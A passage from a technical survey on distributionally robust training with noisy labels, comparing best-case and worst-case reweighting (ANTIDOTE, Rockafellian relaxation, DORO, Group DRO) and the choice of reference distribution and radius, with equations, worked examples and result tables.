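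The easiest photographs have little influence in best-case training, because a label that the classifier already predicts with confidence has almost no pull. At $\gamma=1$, the weight times the pull is largest for a label with a predicted probability of one half.

### ANTIDOTE

Birrell and Ebrahimi (2025), in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels*, build a training method called ANTIDOTE on this idea. It solves

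$$\min_f\;\min_{Q:\;D(Q\,\|\,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell],$$

where $\hat P$ weights all the training examples equally. The distance $D$ is an f-divergence, a family that includes Kullback-Leibler. Each member averages a convex function of the ratio between the two distributions:

$$D(Q\,\|\,\hat P)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\bigl[\phi(Q/\hat P)\bigr],\qquad \phi(1)=0.$$

For Kullback-Leibler, $\phi(t)=t\ln t$. Distributions in such a ball differ only in how they weight the examples. Reweighting cannot correct a wrong label, but it can remove the mislabelled example by setting its weight to zero.

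The inner minimum is over as many weights as there are examples. Duality reduces it to a problem with a single unknown. With a multiplier $\gamma$ on the radius constraint, the best weights are the exponential ones above, and the best-case risk for the Kullback-Leibler ball becomes

$$\max_{\gamma>0}\Bigl\{-\gamma\varepsilon-\gamma\ln\Bigl[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\ell_i/\gamma}\Bigr]\Bigr\}.$$

This expression is concave in $\gamma$, so finding the best value takes little computation. Training alternates between updating the network and updating $\gamma$. On CIFAR-10, 120 epochs (passes through the training data) took 3 minutes 52 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 36 seconds for plain cross-entropy.

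Other divergences, such as an α-divergence, for which $\phi$ is a power function, give a weight of exactly zero to every example whose loss exceeds a threshold. The threshold moves during training, so an example can return later. Birrell and Ebrahimi tested this version on CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise. Between epochs 50 and 200, most of the wrongly labelled examples moved past the threshold, although the algorithm had no information about which labels were wrong.

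### When the best case recovers the true labels

Their main theorem concerns unlimited data and has four substantive conditions:

- Each input has one true class, and its label is wrong with the same probability $r$ at every input.
- At each input, the correct label is more probable than any single wrong one. This follows automatically if $r$ is below one half.
- Some available classifier gives every input its true class with certainty.
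- The loss is zero only when the prediction is certain and matches the label.

The function $\phi$ must also be strictly convex and meet some technical conditions. Kullback-Leibler qualifies, but total variation does not. If the radius is then

$$\varepsilon=r\,\phi(0)+(1-r)\,\phi\Bigl(\frac{1}{1-r}\Bigr),$$

every classifier that minimises the best-case risk predicts the true class with certainty, except perhaps on a set of inputs with probability zero. For Kullback-Leibler, the formula simplifies to

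$$\varepsilon=-\ln(1-r),$$

which is 0.22 at 20% noise and 0.51 at 40%.

In the Kullback-Leibler case, deleting all the wrong labels and scaling up the rest by $1/(1-r)$ gives a distribution at a divergence of exactly $-\ln(1-r)$, on the edge of the ball. The true classifier has zero loss under this distribution. Another classifier can reach zero loss only under a distribution that omits every recorded label that differs from its prediction. If its predictions match a share $a$ of the recorded labels, any such distribution is at a divergence of at least $-\ln a$.

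Suppose that 20% of labels are wrong and the rival differs from the truth only in classifying vans at dusk as cars. These vans make up 5% of the photographs. Even if every wrong label on them is "car", the rival agrees with only $0.95\times0.8+0.05\times0.2=77\%$ of all labels. The ball would need a radius of 0.26 to include the rival, and its radius is smaller than that. A trainer who set the radius at 0.27 would include the rival, so the theorem depends on an accurate noise rate.

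The theorem is a weaker argument for minimising the best case than it first appears. Its first two conditions already ensure that the correct label is the most common one at every input, so a flexible network trained in the ordinary way on unlimited data would also predict the right class. Minimising the best case makes that prediction more certain. It also places a weaker requirement on the set of available classifiers, which must include the true classifier but need not include one that matches the noisy probabilities.

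The theorem also doesn't rule out memorisation. A network that reproduces every recorded label has zero loss at the centre of the ball, so on a finite training set it minimises the best-case risk too. ANTIDOTE can help only if wrong labels have higher losses than correct ones during training. This is common, but networks fitted the wrong labels first on some arithmetic tasks described in the first section.

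The radius formula gives the smallest radius at which a share $r$ of the examples can have zero weight, provided all the others have equal weights. If the other weights are unequal, removing the same share requires a larger radius. Birrell and Ebrahimi therefore treat the formula as a starting point for tuning, and also offer a version that adjusts the radius during training.

### ANTIDOTE's results

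Birrell and Ebrahimi compared ANTIDOTE with other modified losses on CIFAR-10, using the training set-up and most of the rivals' scores from an earlier paper. LDR-KL is the loss of Zhu, Ying and Yang that takes a worst case over class weights within each example. In the asymmetric test, labels moved to a similar class, such as from truck to automobile. The table gives accuracy in percent at the end of training, averaged over three runs:

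| Noise | Cross-entropy | LDR-KL | Best rival loss | ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 91.4 | 91.4 | 91.9 |
| Symmetric, 20% | 75.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 | 90.3 |
| Symmetric, 40% | 58.5 | 85.5 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Symmetric, 60% | 39.2 | 74.9 | 80.4 | 83.2 |
| Symmetric, 80% | 19.0 | 34.8 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| Asymmetric, 40% | 75.3 | 77.7 | 79.4 | 84.6 |

The lead over the best competing method is modest under light symmetric noise and largest under asymmetric noise. On CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, the lead was about 9 points (57.9% against 48.5%).

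The gains are less consistent on labels with real errors. ANTIDOTE reached 72.1% on WebVision, compared with 69.6% for LDR-KL and 66.1% for cross-entropy. It reached 62.2% on the human labels of CIFAR-100N, where cross-entropy reached 55.5% and the best rival was only 0.4 points behind ANTIDOTE. Human errors vary from image to image, which violates the theorem's first condition and may partly explain the small margin over that rival.

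### Rockafellian relaxation

Chen, Chern and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Impact of Labeling Errors on Training via Rockafellian Relaxation*, also minimise over both the classifier and the weights, but they fix a price for changing the weights instead of a radius:

$$\min_f\;\min_Q\;\Bigl\{\sum_i Q_i\ell_i+\gamma\,\mathrm{TV}(\hat P,Q)\Bigr\}.$$

Moving a unit of weight from one example to another costs $\gamma$ and saves the difference between their losses. The best destination is the example with the lowest loss, so the move pays exactly when

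$$\ell_i>\min_j\ell_j+\gamma.$$

Every example with a loss above that line gets zero weight, and its weight moves to the examples with the lowest loss. The rest keep their original weights. For example, three photographs with losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 3.0 get weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0 when $\gamma=1$, and keep their original weights of 1/3 each when $\gamma=3$.

The training algorithm alternates between several epochs of ordinary training with fixed example weights and one update of those weights. A trainer who has an estimate of the noise rate can choose $\gamma$ at each update so that this fraction of the examples gets zero weight, which in effect excludes the examples with the highest losses.

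Chen and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with random wrong labels and told the algorithm the exact noise rate. These are the average accuracies over five runs, in percent, without and with the relaxation:

| Training loss | 10% noise | 20% noise | 30% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.9 → 92.2 | 87.0 → 90.4 | 81.9 → 88.5 |
| Squared error | 91.8 → 93.0 | 89.4 → 91.4 | 86.3 → 90.0 |
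| Absolute error | 92.0 → 90.1 | 83.7 → 87.8 | 88.3 → 83.0 |

The relaxation reliably helps the first two losses. Absolute error already tolerates symmetric noise, and its results varied by several points between runs. Overestimating the noise rate by 5 points reduced the benefit only slightly, and squared error with the relaxation still beat plain squared error at every noise level, reaching 92.6%, 91.3% and 89.4%.

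The largest improvements came near the theoretical limit, which for three classes is 66.7% wrong labels. At that level, random noise no longer preserves the most common label. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish the handwritten digits 0, 1 and 2 with 65% of the labels wrong. Accuracy rose from 46% to 67% with cross-entropy and from 45% to 87% with squared error.

### Evidence against worst-case reweighting

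If a classifier predicts every true class and 20% of the labels are wrong, the mislabelled examples have the highest losses. A method that trains on the fifth of the data with the highest losses would then train only on mislabelled examples. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested whether something like this happens in practice in *DORO*.

They used COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, and compared plain training with two robust methods. One minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share $\alpha$ of the data. The other minimises the worst-case loss over a ball defined by the χ² divergence, another f-divergence. On the original data, both robust methods were less accurate than plain training, and their accuracy jumped up and down between epochs.

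Zhai and colleagues then removed 1,000 of the 5,049 training examples, in five rounds that each deleted the 200 with the highest loss. Both robust methods became accurate and stable. This alone does not show that wrong labels had caused the problem, since the procedure also removes difficult examples with correct labels. They got better evidence by flipping 20% of the remaining labels at random, which made both robust methods much less accurate and less stable but affected plain training only slightly.

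Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, found larger losses with Group DRO, which minimises the loss of whichever known group is doing worst. Their main test was Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a classifier can mistake the background for the bird. The measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations is lowest. Jo and colleagues flipped each training label with a fixed probability and averaged three runs:

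| Data set | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| CelebA (blond hair in portraits) | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 69.0 | 57.6 | 57.2 | 50.1 |

With 30% noise, Group DRO does worse on Waterbirds than plain training without added noise (62.6%). The table does not show how far plain training would fall under the same noise, so minimising the worst case may not account for all of the drop. But a different weighting rule avoided most of the drop. POTER, which Jo and colleagues propose, ignores the losses and gives more weight to training images that resemble a small set of validation images with clean labels. It still reached 85.3% on Waterbirds at 30% noise.

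Group DRO reweights whole groups, so it does not favour a wrong label over a correct one in the same group. It could still fail if the groups follow the recorded labels, because a small group can fill with mislabelled examples from a larger one. The training set has 56 waterbirds on land and 3,498 landbirds on land. Flipping 30% of the labels would leave about 39 true waterbirds in the first group and add about 1,049 landbirds, so the group that most needs extra weight would be 96% mislabelled.

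In a regression experiment in *Noise Tolerance of Distributionally Robust Learning*, Dakhmouche, Lunati and Gorji (2026) trained a neural network to predict the final state of a fluid flow from its initial state, after corrupting 30% of the training data. With heavy-tailed noise, which includes occasional enormous errors, Wasserstein robust training did significantly worse than ordinary least squares training. With Gaussian noise, the two did about equally well.

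This result is weaker evidence about labels, because the noise was added to numerical outputs, where an error can be of any size, whereas a wrong class label is one of a few alternatives. The network also did not meet the conditions under which the formula used for training equals the true worst case. Dakhmouche and colleagues suggest that earlier work missed the problem because it focused on image classification, where the data are bounded. The theory is more favourable for linear models, for which Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) prove in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* that Wasserstein robust regression is insensitive to the noise level.

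### Correct examples with high losses

Defenders of the worst case can reply that rare and difficult examples, like mislabelled ones, have high losses, and that a classifier often has most to learn from them. Jo and colleagues make this point against methods that raise the weight of high-loss examples, since these methods emphasise wrong labels along with rare cases. Methods that lower the weight have the same problem, since they discount rare cases along with wrong labels.

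Chen and colleagues measured the trade-off on 48,000 handwritten digits, of which 9,600 had wrong labels, and also perturbed the images adversarially during training. By the end, the algorithm had removed or nearly removed 9,286 of the wrongly labelled examples and 1,151 of the 38,400 correctly labelled ones. Removing 3% of the correct examples would do little harm if they were a random sample, but examples with high losses are unlikely to be one.

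Minimising the best case could remove the rare groups in Waterbirds from training. The two groups contain 240 photographs between them, or 5% of the training set, and a radius set for 20% noise could delete 959. On clean labels, plain training misclassifies more than a third of the test images in its worst group, so training images from that group would probably be among the first to lose weight. Co-Teaching also trains on low-loss examples, and its poor balanced accuracy on the skin images is some indirect evidence of this risk.

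ANTIDOTE's good results do not refute this objection, because they are average accuracies, mostly on data sets with equally common classes. Such an average would barely fall if the method ignored a group that makes up 1% of the data.

Consistent errors are a more serious problem, because they can make the method discard correct labels and keep wrong ones. If annotators label most vans at dusk as cars, a classifier that learns this pattern has high losses on the correctly labelled vans, so best-case training deletes them.

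### Trimming first, then taking a worst case

DORO, which stands for distributional and outlier robust optimisation, combines the two directions. Zhai and colleagues assume that a share $\eta$ of the training distribution is arbitrary contamination:

$$P_{\text{train}}=(1-\eta)P+\eta\tilde P.$$

They minimise the lowest worst-case risk among all clean distributions $P$ that fit this equation. In practice, the algorithm sorts each batch by loss, drops the fraction $\eta$ with the highest losses, and applies CVaR or the χ² method to the rest. Suppose a batch of ten has one wrongly labelled example with loss 3.0, two hard but correctly labelled examples with losses 1.2 and 0.9, and seven easy examples with loss 0.1. Without trimming, a method that trains on the two highest-loss examples would use the wrongly labelled one and the one with loss 1.2. After trimming one example, it would use the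 two hard but correctly labelled ones.

Zhai and colleagues prove that if the losses have a bounded second moment and the trimmed share is at least the real contamination, the CVaR of the fitted model on clean data exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most a constant times $\sqrt\eta$. They also prove that no method that uses only the contaminated data can guarantee a better rate.

In experiments without added noise, trimming improved the worst-group accuracy of CVaR on all three data sets:

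| Data set | Plain training | CVaR | CVaR with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8 | 68.2 | 69.1 |
| CelebA | 53.9 | 66.4 | 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 64.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 |

These figures depend on choosing the settings with a validation set whose group memberships are known, and Zhai and colleagues found no satisfactory way to choose them without one. In a separate experiment on CelebA, trimming 0.5% gave the best worst-group accuracy, and trimming too much lowered both worst-group and average accuracy. The method works only if mislabelled examples have higher losses than the rare examples it is meant to protect. When 20% of the labels are wrong and a rare group makes up 1% of the data, trimming could remove much of the group even if their losses overlap only slightly.

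Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, build the trimming into the distance. They assume that the data have undergone small shifts, which a Wasserstein ball can cover, and that a share $\eta$ has also been replaced with anything at all. Their distance ignores the most expensive share of the transport:

$$W_p^{\eta}(P,Q)=\min_{P':\;\mathrm{TV}(P',P)\le\eta}W_p(P',Q).$$

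The ambiguity set contains every distribution within $\varepsilon$ of the data by this measure that also satisfies an assumption about clean data, such as a bound on its covariance. Without that assumption, the adversary could place a share $\eta$ of the probability arbitrarily far away. Unlike DORO, the method takes a worst case throughout and relies on the assumption about clean data to exclude outliers.

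With $p=1$ and bounded covariance, the excess risk is at most a constant times

$$L\bigl(\varepsilon+\sqrt{d\,\eta}\bigr),$$

where $L$ is the steepest slope of the best model's loss and $d$ is the number of dimensions. Nietert and colleagues note that the excess risk of the standard Wasserstein method has no upper limit in some simple regression problems with the same contamination. But their own bound is loose in high dimensions. With 1,000 features and 20% of the data corrupted, $\sqrt{d\eta}$ is already about 14. They reduce the problem for losses that depend on only a few combinations of the features.

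They also object that an earlier best-case method requires non-convex optimisation, even for simple models. This matters for logistic regression, whose worst-case problem is convex, but little for neural networks, whose training is non-convex either way.

### Does the objection reach a ball over labels?

Group DRO, CVaR and the Kullback-Leibler ball can all give one training example more weight than another. The conditional ball of Guo and colleagues changes only the labels, so the step from 33% to 90% in the opening example is impossible under it.

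To compare the two kinds of adversary, take a large collection of similar-looking vans, 20% of them recorded as cars. Use cross-entropy, let the classifier make any prediction, and keep the recorded labels as the reference. Each objective then has an exact solution:

| Objective | Best predicted probability of "van" |
|---|---|
| Worst-case reweighting, $\gamma=1$ | 0.67 |
| Worst case over labels, $\varrho=0.1$ | 0.72 |
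| Plain training | 0.80 |
| Best case over labels, $\varrho=0.1$ | 0.82 |
| Best-case reweighting, $\gamma=1$ | 1.00 |

For a predicted probability $t$, worst-case reweighting minimises $0.8/t+0.2/(1-t)$, and best-case reweighting maximises $0.8t+0.2(1-t)$. The worst case over labels moves a tenth of the probability from "van" to "car" on the correctly labelled photographs, which leaves a total of $0.8\times0.9=0.72$ on "van". It cannot raise the loss on the wrongly labelled photographs, because "car" is already the label with the highest loss.

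All five objectives choose "van". With unlimited data and a flexible classifier, even worst-case reweighting only reduces confidence here, so its failures in the experiments probably come from finite data. A network can fit individual mislabelled examples, and the reweighting increases the weight on those examples.

Some experimental evidence also distinguishes the two kinds of worst case. Birrell and Ebrahimi point out that LDR-KL does not reweight the examples. At 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, it scored 74.9%, against 39.2% for cross-entropy. The comparison is imperfect because LDR-KL's neighbourhood is centred on equal class weights instead of a label distribution, and because a high penalty keeps its adversary weak.

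A milder form of the objection does apply to the label ball. For the clear van recorded as "car", the estimated posterior was 0.13 for a car and 0.87 for a van. With two classes and a separate radius of $\varrho=0.1$, the worst case raises "car" to 0.23, which restores part of the wrong label that the noise model had removed. With a shared budget, the worst case could restore the wrong label completely, but could never give it more weight than plain training does. The best case would instead lower "car" to 0.03.

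The better direction for this photograph depends on whether the classifier is right about it. The best case moves probability towards the class the classifier already predicts, and the worst case moves it away. If the classifier recognises the van, the best case corrects the label. If it has learned from the annotators' labels to classify vans at dusk as cars, the best case reinforces the mistake, and the worst case moves some probability back to "van".

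## Which reference distribution to use

The reference distribution is the centre of the ball, and it largely determines which class training favours for each photograph, whether training uses the worst case or the best case over labels. The reference can be the recorded labels, a majority vote among annotators, an estimated true-label posterior, or pseudo-labels for only the examples where that posterior is confident.

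### Comparing the candidates

Raw labels are appealing largely because they need no estimation. Robust logistic regression uses them, as does *Dual-Granularity Learning for Regression with Continuous Noisy Labels* (2026) in a robust extension for numerical labels. Label relaxation also starts from them. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) describes this method as replacing each recorded label with the set of all distributions that give the other classes a total probability of at most $\alpha$. That set is the total variation ball of radius $\alpha$ around the recorded label. Label relaxation takes the best case over this set, so any prediction inside it has zero loss.

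In the worst-case direction, with cross-entropy and a separate ball at each photograph, the best prediction gives the recorded label probability $1-\varrho$ and divides the rest equally among the other classes. Label smoothing, which takes a share $\alpha$ of the label's probability and spreads it evenly over all $K$ classes, trains towards the same target when $\varrho=\alpha(K-1)/K$.

To compare the centres, suppose that cars and vans are equally common and that every photograph has one true class. Three annotators each record 10% of the cars as vans and 30% of the vans as cars, independently of one another. The posterior in this table uses only the votes and the correct error rates:

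| Centre | Average distance from the true labels | Photographs used |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's label | 0.20 | 100% |
| Share of the three votes | 0.20 | 100% |
| Majority vote | 0.12 | 100% |
| Soft posterior | 0.16 | 100% |
| Pseudo-labels with a posterior ratio of at least 1.5 | 0.04 | 78% |

Averaging the votes does not bring the centre closer to the truth, however many annotators there are, because on average 30% of them still call a van a car. A majority vote improves, to 0.09 with five annotators, but only because their errors are independent, and it cannot remove errors they share. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, point out that with a fixed number of annotators, more examples generally do not remove this kind of bias.

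Average distance from the truth is a poor guide for choosing between the soft posterior and the majority vote, even though the majority vote is closer. For example, 56% of the photographs with two votes for "car" and one for "van" are cars. The majority vote labels all of them "car" and gets 44% wrong at full weight. The posterior of (0.56, 0.44) is never exactly right for a single photograph, but because it matches the proportions of cars and vans in the group, it gives the correct expected loss at radius zero for a classifier that cannot tell these photographs apart.

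Hanada and Futami instead correct the group average by applying backward correction to the labels themselves. If a true car counts as 1 and a true van as 0, a recorded "car" becomes 1.17 and a recorded "van" becomes −0.5. These values can correct an average over many photographs, but neither is a probability, so neither can serve as the reference for a single photograph.

### The radius that raw labels need

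If each input has one true class, a recorded label is either right or at the maximum distance of 1 from the true label. Separate balls around the raw labels would therefore need a radius of $\varrho=1$ to contain the true label for every input. If the inputs share a budget instead, the average $\varrho$ must be at least $r$, the share of wrong labels.

That is already too much at moderate noise rates. Suppose a classifier disagrees with a share $e$ of the recorded labels. An adversary with a shared budget can change a further share $\varrho$ of the labels on which they agree, so the worst-case error rate is

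$$\min(1,\;e+\varrho).$$

A classifier that always finds the true class disagrees with exactly the wrong labels, so $e=r$. With $\varrho=r$, its worst-case error rate is $2r$, although its real error rate is zero. The guaranteed upper limit on its error rate is therefore 40% at 20% noise and 100% at 50% noise. With two classes, the set at $\varrho=0.5$ also contains the distribution in which both classes are equally likely for every photograph, and the classifier with the lowest worst-case cross-entropy assigns each class a probability of one half on every photograph. *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?* objects more generally that a ball large enough to reach the clean distribution may also contain distributions far from it.

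The same distance appears in a guarantee for a method that has no ambiguity set. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization*, define the margin as the predicted probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other class. They add a term to the training loss that rewards large margins and gives less weight to the share $\alpha$ of examples with the lowest margins. Their theorem allows any kind of label noise. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it bounds the gap between the margin risk on clean labels and its estimate from noisy ones by

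$$\text{complexity}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{s}}+\delta_w+\alpha+\text{temperature}.$$

Here $s$ is the number of examples in a training batch, and the temperature controls how gradually the weights fall. The term $\delta_w$ is the order-1 Wasserstein distance between the noisy and clean label distributions at each input, averaged over inputs. If the distance between any two different labels is 1 and each input has one true class, $\delta_w$ equals the noise rate $r$.

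A supporting lemma bounds the part due to wrong labels and filtering by $2\delta_w+\alpha$. With 50% noise and $\alpha=0.15$, this bound is 1.15, while the risk ranges from −1 to 1. The actual gap can also be large. A classifier that is nearly certain of the true class everywhere has a clean margin risk close to −1, but its margin risk is about −0.15 when half the labels are wrong, even after the lowest 15% of margins are removed. The whole bound is looser still because Shi and colleagues set the temperature to 1 in their experiments.

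$\delta_w$ is a property of the data, so changing the training algorithm's settings cannot reduce it. A trainer can only replace the raw labels with a reference distribution closer to the true one.

### Why no radius overturns the centre

The radius cannot make up for a centre that favours the wrong class. The previous sections gave the best prediction for a single photograph, and for cross-entropy it is the most even distribution within the ball. To find it, lower the highest probabilities to a common ceiling $u$ and raise the lowest to a common floor $l$:

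$$Q_k=\min\bigl(u,\;\max(l,\;\hat P_k)\bigr).$$

Increasing the radius can create ties, but it never ranks a class above one that is more probable under the reference distribution. With a linear loss, the best prediction spreads its probability evenly over the top few classes in the reference. If the reference gives "car" a probability of 0.7 for a photograph of a van, a larger radius can lower the classifier's confidence in "car" or produce a tie, but it cannot rank "van" above "car".

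The argument extends to other losses. Suppose the reference gives "car" more probability than "van" but the prediction does the opposite. If the loss treats all classes alike and every label change uses the same amount of the budget, swapping the two predicted probabilities never raises the worst-case loss. This also holds when the photographs share the budget.

If the adversary can make some label changes more easily than others, the most probable label can change. Let the reference be (0.4, 0.35, 0.25) for car, van and truck, and suppose the adversary can only change "car" to "truck". If it can move at least 0.075 of the probability, the most even distribution it can reach is (0.325, 0.35, 0.325), which makes "van" the most probable label. How easy each change should be depends on which mistakes annotators are likely to make, and that information comes from a noise model.

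When all label changes count equally toward the radius, a wrong centre can therefore be corrected only by other examples, because the classifier uses the same weights for all of them. If a network cannot tell 100 vans apart and 40 of them are recorded as cars, plain training gives each a 0.6 probability of "van", so the correct labels outvote the wrong ones. With a separate ball around each raw label, the best predicted probability of "van" is $0.6(1-\varrho)$, which falls to a tie at $\varrho=1/6$. A larger radius thus shrinks the majority that corrects the errors. If 60 of the vans are recorded as cars, the prediction is "car" or a tie at every radius.

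A network that can distinguish all 100 centres may instead memorise each one separately, in which case the vote never happens. Limiting the network's confidence could delay this memorisation.

### An earlier result for reweighting

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved a similar result for adversaries that reweight examples in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* Their ambiguity set is an f-divergence ball around the joint distribution of inputs and labels.

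When the loss is the error rate, every example is either right or wrong, and the adversary gives the wrong ones more weight. For a given radius, the worst-case error rate therefore depends only on the ordinary error rate. In a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.1, an error rate of 10% becomes about 26% in the worst case, and 20% becomes about 40%. The classifier with the lower ordinary error rate also has the lower worst-case error rate, as long as its worst-case rate is below 100%. This holds for any model and for finite samples. For a shared ball over labels, the formula $\min(1,e+\varrho)$ gives the same ranking.

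For the losses that people use in training, the result needs stronger conditions:

- The function $\phi$ that defines the divergence is differentiable.
- The classifier can be any measurable function, and the training distribution is known exactly.
- The loss is classification-calibrated, meaning that minimising it leads to the most probable class, and it treats the classes alike. Cross-entropy qualifies.

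Robust training then chooses the most probable class under the training distribution, except perhaps on inputs that have no weight in the worst case. When the training labels are noisy, that class is the most probable noisy label.

With finite data and a less flexible model, Hu and colleagues prove a weaker statement for classifiers that output a single score. Any solution of the robust problem, even a local one, is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which reacts more strongly to outliers. This may explain why, in their experiments with linear models on eight data sets without added label noise, robust training always had a higher test error than ordinary training, by 0.1 to 5.6 points.

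They blame the adversary's freedom to weight each example independently. Their remedy lets the adversary reweight only whole groups defined by the user, so the theorems no longer apply. On a data set of blood donors, this lowered the worst-case error over changes in class shares from 62% to 37%, but raised the ordinary error from 22% to 33%. Unequal penalties for changing labels work in a similar way. In both cases, robust training can depart from the reference's preferred class only because someone has supplied information about how the data may differ from the reference.

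### How AdaptCDRP builds its centre

Guo and colleagues put most of that information into the centre. Their training algorithm, AdaptCDRP, builds it as follows:

1. Two networks train on the noisy labels for a limited warm-up period, before they have memorised many errors.
2. The algorithm picks the examples with the smallest losses and treats their apparent classes as true. It counts how often each annotator recorded each class for them, and these frequencies become the transition probabilities.
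3. Each network's predictions serve as the prior probabilities for the other. Bayes's rule combines them with the transition probabilities of the recorded labels to give a posterior for every example.
4. If the most probable class is at least $C$ times as probable as the runner-up, the example receives that class as its pseudo-label. Otherwise it stays out of the reference distribution for the time being.
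5. The networks train on the worst-case loss around the pseudo-labels, and the algorithm updates the multiplier $\gamma$. It then recomputes the posteriors and continues.

The posterior in step 3 follows Dawid and Skene's formula, with the other network's prediction in place of the overall class shares. Suppose one annotator, with the error rates from the table, labels a photograph "car", and let $C=1.5$. The annotator is three times as likely to give that label to a car as to a van. If the other network gives "van" a probability of at least 0.82, the pseudo-label is "van", which replaces the annotator's label. Changing the radius cannot do this. If the probability is at most 0.67, the pseudo-label is "car". Between those values, the algorithm leaves the photograph out.

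Guo and colleagues set $C$ by hand, although the ratio test in their two-class theorem ties it to the radius. Using $C=4$ with $\varrho=0.1$ filters the data as if the radius were 0.3. The algorithm then drops every two-class photograph whose top posterior is between 0.6 and 0.8, even though the theorem's test would assign each of them a class. A stricter threshold can make sense in practice, because the theorem assumes that the error in each posterior is within the radius, and errors in the counted transition probabilities may be larger. But $C$ is then a separate setting to tune, and the theorem does not justify its value.

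### What the filter loses

Confident pseudo-labels came closest to the truth in the table, but using them meant discarding 22% of the photographs. The remaining photographs are no longer a random sample, so a bound on the worst-case risk covers only photographs like them. The theory does not require discarding the uncertain ones. When an uncertain photograph has its own ball, the recommended prediction is one half. Training towards one half discourages confident predictions on such photographs, whereas removing them leaves the network's predictions on them unconstrained.

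Shi and colleagues' experiments give some idea of the trade-off, although their filter only lowers the weights of examples and doesn't delete them. On CIFAR-100 with 20% noise and $\alpha=0.15$, somewhat more than 78% of the examples below the threshold had wrong labels. Deleting every example below the threshold would have reduced the noise rate from 20% to about 10% and removed about 4% of the correctly labelled examples. Raising $\alpha$ would remove more mislabelled examples, but also more correctly labelled ones.

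Their method, added to Zhu and colleagues' simple classifier on DINOv2 features, raised accuracy from 95.7% to 97.2% on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels and from 83.2% to 84.0% on CIFAR-100N. But these averages would not show any harm to rare classes.

Turning the posterior into a hard label can cause that harm. A truck might be ten times as likely as a car to produce a particular blurred photograph, in a collection with twenty cars for every truck. The posterior odds are then two to one for a car, which is enough to pass at $C=1.5$. These odds are correct, so a third of such photographs show trucks. But all of them get the pseudo-label "car", so the reference distribution puts no weight on "truck" for these photographs. A soft posterior would have kept a third of the weight there.

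### How errors feed back

The posterior depends on the networks, and the networks then train on labels derived from it. For the van recorded as a car, a prior of 0.65 for "van" gives the pseudo-label "car", and training then lowers the prior, while a prior of 0.83 gives "van", and training raises it. A modest difference in the prior after the warm-up can therefore determine the label permanently.

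The warm-up itself introduces an error. A network trained on recorded labels learns how often annotators write "car", not how often the photograph shows one. If half the photographs in a group of similar ones show cars, annotators with the error rates above record 60% of the group as cars. A prior of 0.6 and a recorded "car" then give a posterior of 0.82 instead of the correct 0.75, because the calculation double-counts the annotators' tendency to write "car". Calibrating the network on held-out noisy labels would not fix this. Hanada and Futami warn that recalibrating towards the annotators' agreement can make predicted probabilities less accurate about the true labels.

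Small-loss selection can also bias the transition probabilities. Like the method of Birrell and Ebrahimi, it relies on a link between high losses and wrong labels, so it tends to remove the mislabelled examples needed to estimate the noise. Suppose each photograph has one label, and the selection keeps 90% of the correctly labelled examples and 20% of the mislabelled ones. If 30% of vans are labelled as cars, the rate among the selected examples is only 9%. For a van recorded as a car, with a prior of 0.9 for "van", the true transition matrix gives odds of three to one for "van". The matrix estimated from the selected examples gives odds of 1.25 to one for "car", so the algorithm drops an example that it should have corrected. With several annotators the bias is probably smaller, because one annotator can mislabel an example that the others' labels make easy to classify.

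Hanada and Futami estimate error rates in two-class problems without selecting examples by their loss. They use a fixed classifier to divide the examples into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. In each group they record how often each of two annotators writes "car" and how often both do. These six frequencies determine the four error rates and the share of cars in each group, provided that three conditions hold. The annotators must err independently, at rates that depend only on the true class, each must write "car" more often for cars than for vans, and the groups must contain different shares of cars. The classifier need not be well calibrated, which is useful after a warm-up on noisy labels.

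Using two networks is meant to weaken the feedback, since neither supplies its own prior. This works to the extent that they make different mistakes. *CA2C* (Sheng, 2025) goes further by training the two models under different learning paradigms and having them generate labels for each other, with the stated aim of reducing the accumulation of errors. Different training methods can help with random labelling errors that one model memorises and the other does not. But if nearly every van at dusk is labelled "car", both models will probably learn this error and confirm it in each other's labels.

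## How large the radius should be

Even a good reference distribution contains some error, and the radius should cover that error and little more. How much error a radius covers depends on $\kappa$ and $p$ as well as $\varepsilon$, because the share of label probability that can move is $\varrho=(\varepsilon/\kappa)^p$. A radius of $\varepsilon=0.1$ lets 10% of the probability move if $\kappa=1$ and $p=1$, 1% if $\kappa=1$ and $p=2$, and 40% if $\kappa=0.25$ and $p=1$. A paper should report $\varrho$ and whether each example has its own budget or all examples share one.

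### Making the ball contain the truth

Much of the literature chooses the radius so that the ball contains the true distribution with a stated probability, such as 95%. Suppose the reference distribution is the share of each class among $m$ correctly labelled photographs of one kind, drawn at random. With $K$ classes, a standard argument shows that

$$\mathrm{TV}(P^*,\hat P)\;\le\;\frac12\sqrt{\frac{K-1}{m}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

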